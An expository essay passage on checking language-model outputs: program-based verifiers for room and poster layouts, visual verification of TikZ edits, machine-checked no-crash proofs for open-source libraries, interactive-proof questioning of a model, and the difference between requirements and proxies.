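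These programs automate a check that already had a definite answer, since a proposed counterexample either works or doesn't. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tries the method on requests that nobody had fully defined, such as a dorm room for one messy student and one neat one. The user labels about ten generated layouts as good or bad. GPT-5.4 then writes 50 short programs that measure distances and check whether objects overlap and which way they face. Each program votes yes or no, or abstains. A method called Weaver uses the user's labels and the programs' votes on unlabeled layouts to estimate how reliable each program is, and the weighted vote decides whether a layout counts as good.

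Zhang and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted layouts that are good and the share of good layouts that the verifier accepts. The combined programs averaged 0.84 on 13 room tasks and 0.79 on 13 poster tasks, while the best panels of language-model judges averaged 0.49 and 0.59. Scores on individual poster tasks ranged from 0.38 to 0.94.

They also put the combined verifier in a loop for five of the room tasks. A human evaluator approved 90 percent of the final layouts when the generator received detailed feedback and 66 percent when it received only pass or fail. The evaluator approved 41 percent with a vision model as judge and 23 percent with no verifier. On one task, the pass/fail loop used all ten permitted rounds every time, yet the evaluator approved every final layout, so the verifier had probably been rejecting good layouts.

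Combining 50 programs helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If each program were independently right 70 percent of the time, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The measured scores are well below that, as one would expect when a single model writes all 50 programs from the same ten labels. The labels also reflect one user's taste, including preferences the user didn't state in the request. For example, a user who asks for matching nightstands usually assumes that they belong at the head of the bed.

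The programs could read each object's exact position from the layout data. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, studied a case without that advantage. A model edits TikZ code, which draws diagrams, in response to instructions such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark. Compiling the code shows only that its syntax is valid. In one verifier, a model writes a program to test, for example, whether a circle is now blue and twice as wide, but another learned model must first find the circle in the picture. The best verifier they tested had an F1 score of 0.815. A wrong approval ended the loop before the drawing was right, and for the stronger of their two generators, preventing wrong approvals mattered more than feedback did.

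### Formalizing one question completely

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checkable proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for *fuzzing*, which means running software on many generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A proof covers every input within its bounds, while fuzzing tests only a sample.

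Each proof concerns an entry point, a small test program that feeds an input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Within those bounds, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

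The proofs do not cover larger inputs, versions compiled for other processors, or code that the entry points never reach. They also hold only if the model of the processor and operating system matches the real ones. And they don't show that a library works as intended. A password checker that accepted every password would pass, because it would never crash.

As with other certificates, producing the proof takes most of the effort. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took people 20 person-years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) covers 123 libraries, with an average of about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete some proofs, and some of the bugs it found had gone undetected for years.

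### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

A person who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it by questioning the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes this exchange as an interactive proof, in which a powerful *prover* (the model) tries to convince a weaker *verifier* (the person), who chooses the questions.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes one check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

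*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by *r* after each passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim.

This rule works whatever strategy the model uses. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never grows. A score that can't be negative and never averages more than 1 has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

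Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and breaks one of them. For each check, the organizer draws one of the 20 at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. If the organizer makes no mistakes, the schedule passes each check with probability 0.95, so it takes 59 checks to reduce the chance of accepting it to 5 percent. Checking every requirement once would take only 20 checks and would be certain to find the conflict.

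Human error makes long reviews less reliable. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time, the rule needs 60 passes. A mistake in any of them could lead the organizer to reject a correct schedule, so even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is only 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent. The organizer can ask other questions to understand the schedule, but the answers don't count as evidence, because the model could steer the conversation away from the conflict.

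Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to catch a single error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. In Freivalds' test, a person picks a random column vector *x* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *AB* and *C* differ in an entry in column *j*, then whatever the other entries of *x* are, at most one of the two possible values of *x*ⱼ can hide the difference. A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and five independent tests with probability at most 1/32. For *n* × *n* matrices, each test takes roughly 3*n*² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes *n*³.

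In the paper's example, five such tests meet targets of at most 5 percent false acceptances and 10 percent false rejections, while one direct multiplication by hand misses the first target. But this result depends on assumed rates of human error. If the assumed mental load of the direct multiplication is halved, it also meets both targets. The paper's experiments used only language models, so they don't show which assumption is more accurate.

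The method applies only to statements with decidable truth values. A claim must be definitely true or false, and a false one must have a known chance of failing a check, but the person doesn't need to be able to compute whether it is true. "No speaker has two sessions at once" qualifies, but "This summary is fair to both sides" doesn't if competent judges would disagree about it, even if the model has given many good answers.

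### Requirements and proxies

A check enlarges the checkable part of a request if every output that satisfies the user must pass it. Otherwise, the check tests a proxy. The word limit is a requirement, because a 230-word summary can't be what the user asked for. Giving each side the same number of words is a proxy for fairness. A fair summary may need more space for the more complicated argument, and a loop that enforced equal space would reject it. The same loop would accept an unfair summary that gives each side 100 words but misstates one of them.

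By this test, splitting a request enlarges the checkable part as long as the model sorts the constraints correctly. The programs that check counterexamples also enlarge it, because a counterexample has to meet the conditions they test. The room verifiers partly enlarge it and partly substitute a proxy. A rule that a chair can't intersect a music stand checks something every user wants, but a rule requiring five objects on the floor would only stand in for the user's idea of a messy student. The library proofs show that the code doesn't crash, which is a real requirement of secure software, and they become a proxy only if someone takes them to show that the code is secure. Questioning a model adds no new criteria, but it can make a decidable claim easy enough for a person to check.

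An intermediate artifact can therefore ground only part of an open-ended task, because it covers only some of the requirements. A user can enlarge that part by adding requirements that a program can check. For example, if the user asks for one exact quotation from each side, a program can confirm that both quotations appear in the sources, but someone still has to judge whether they represent the two sides fairly.
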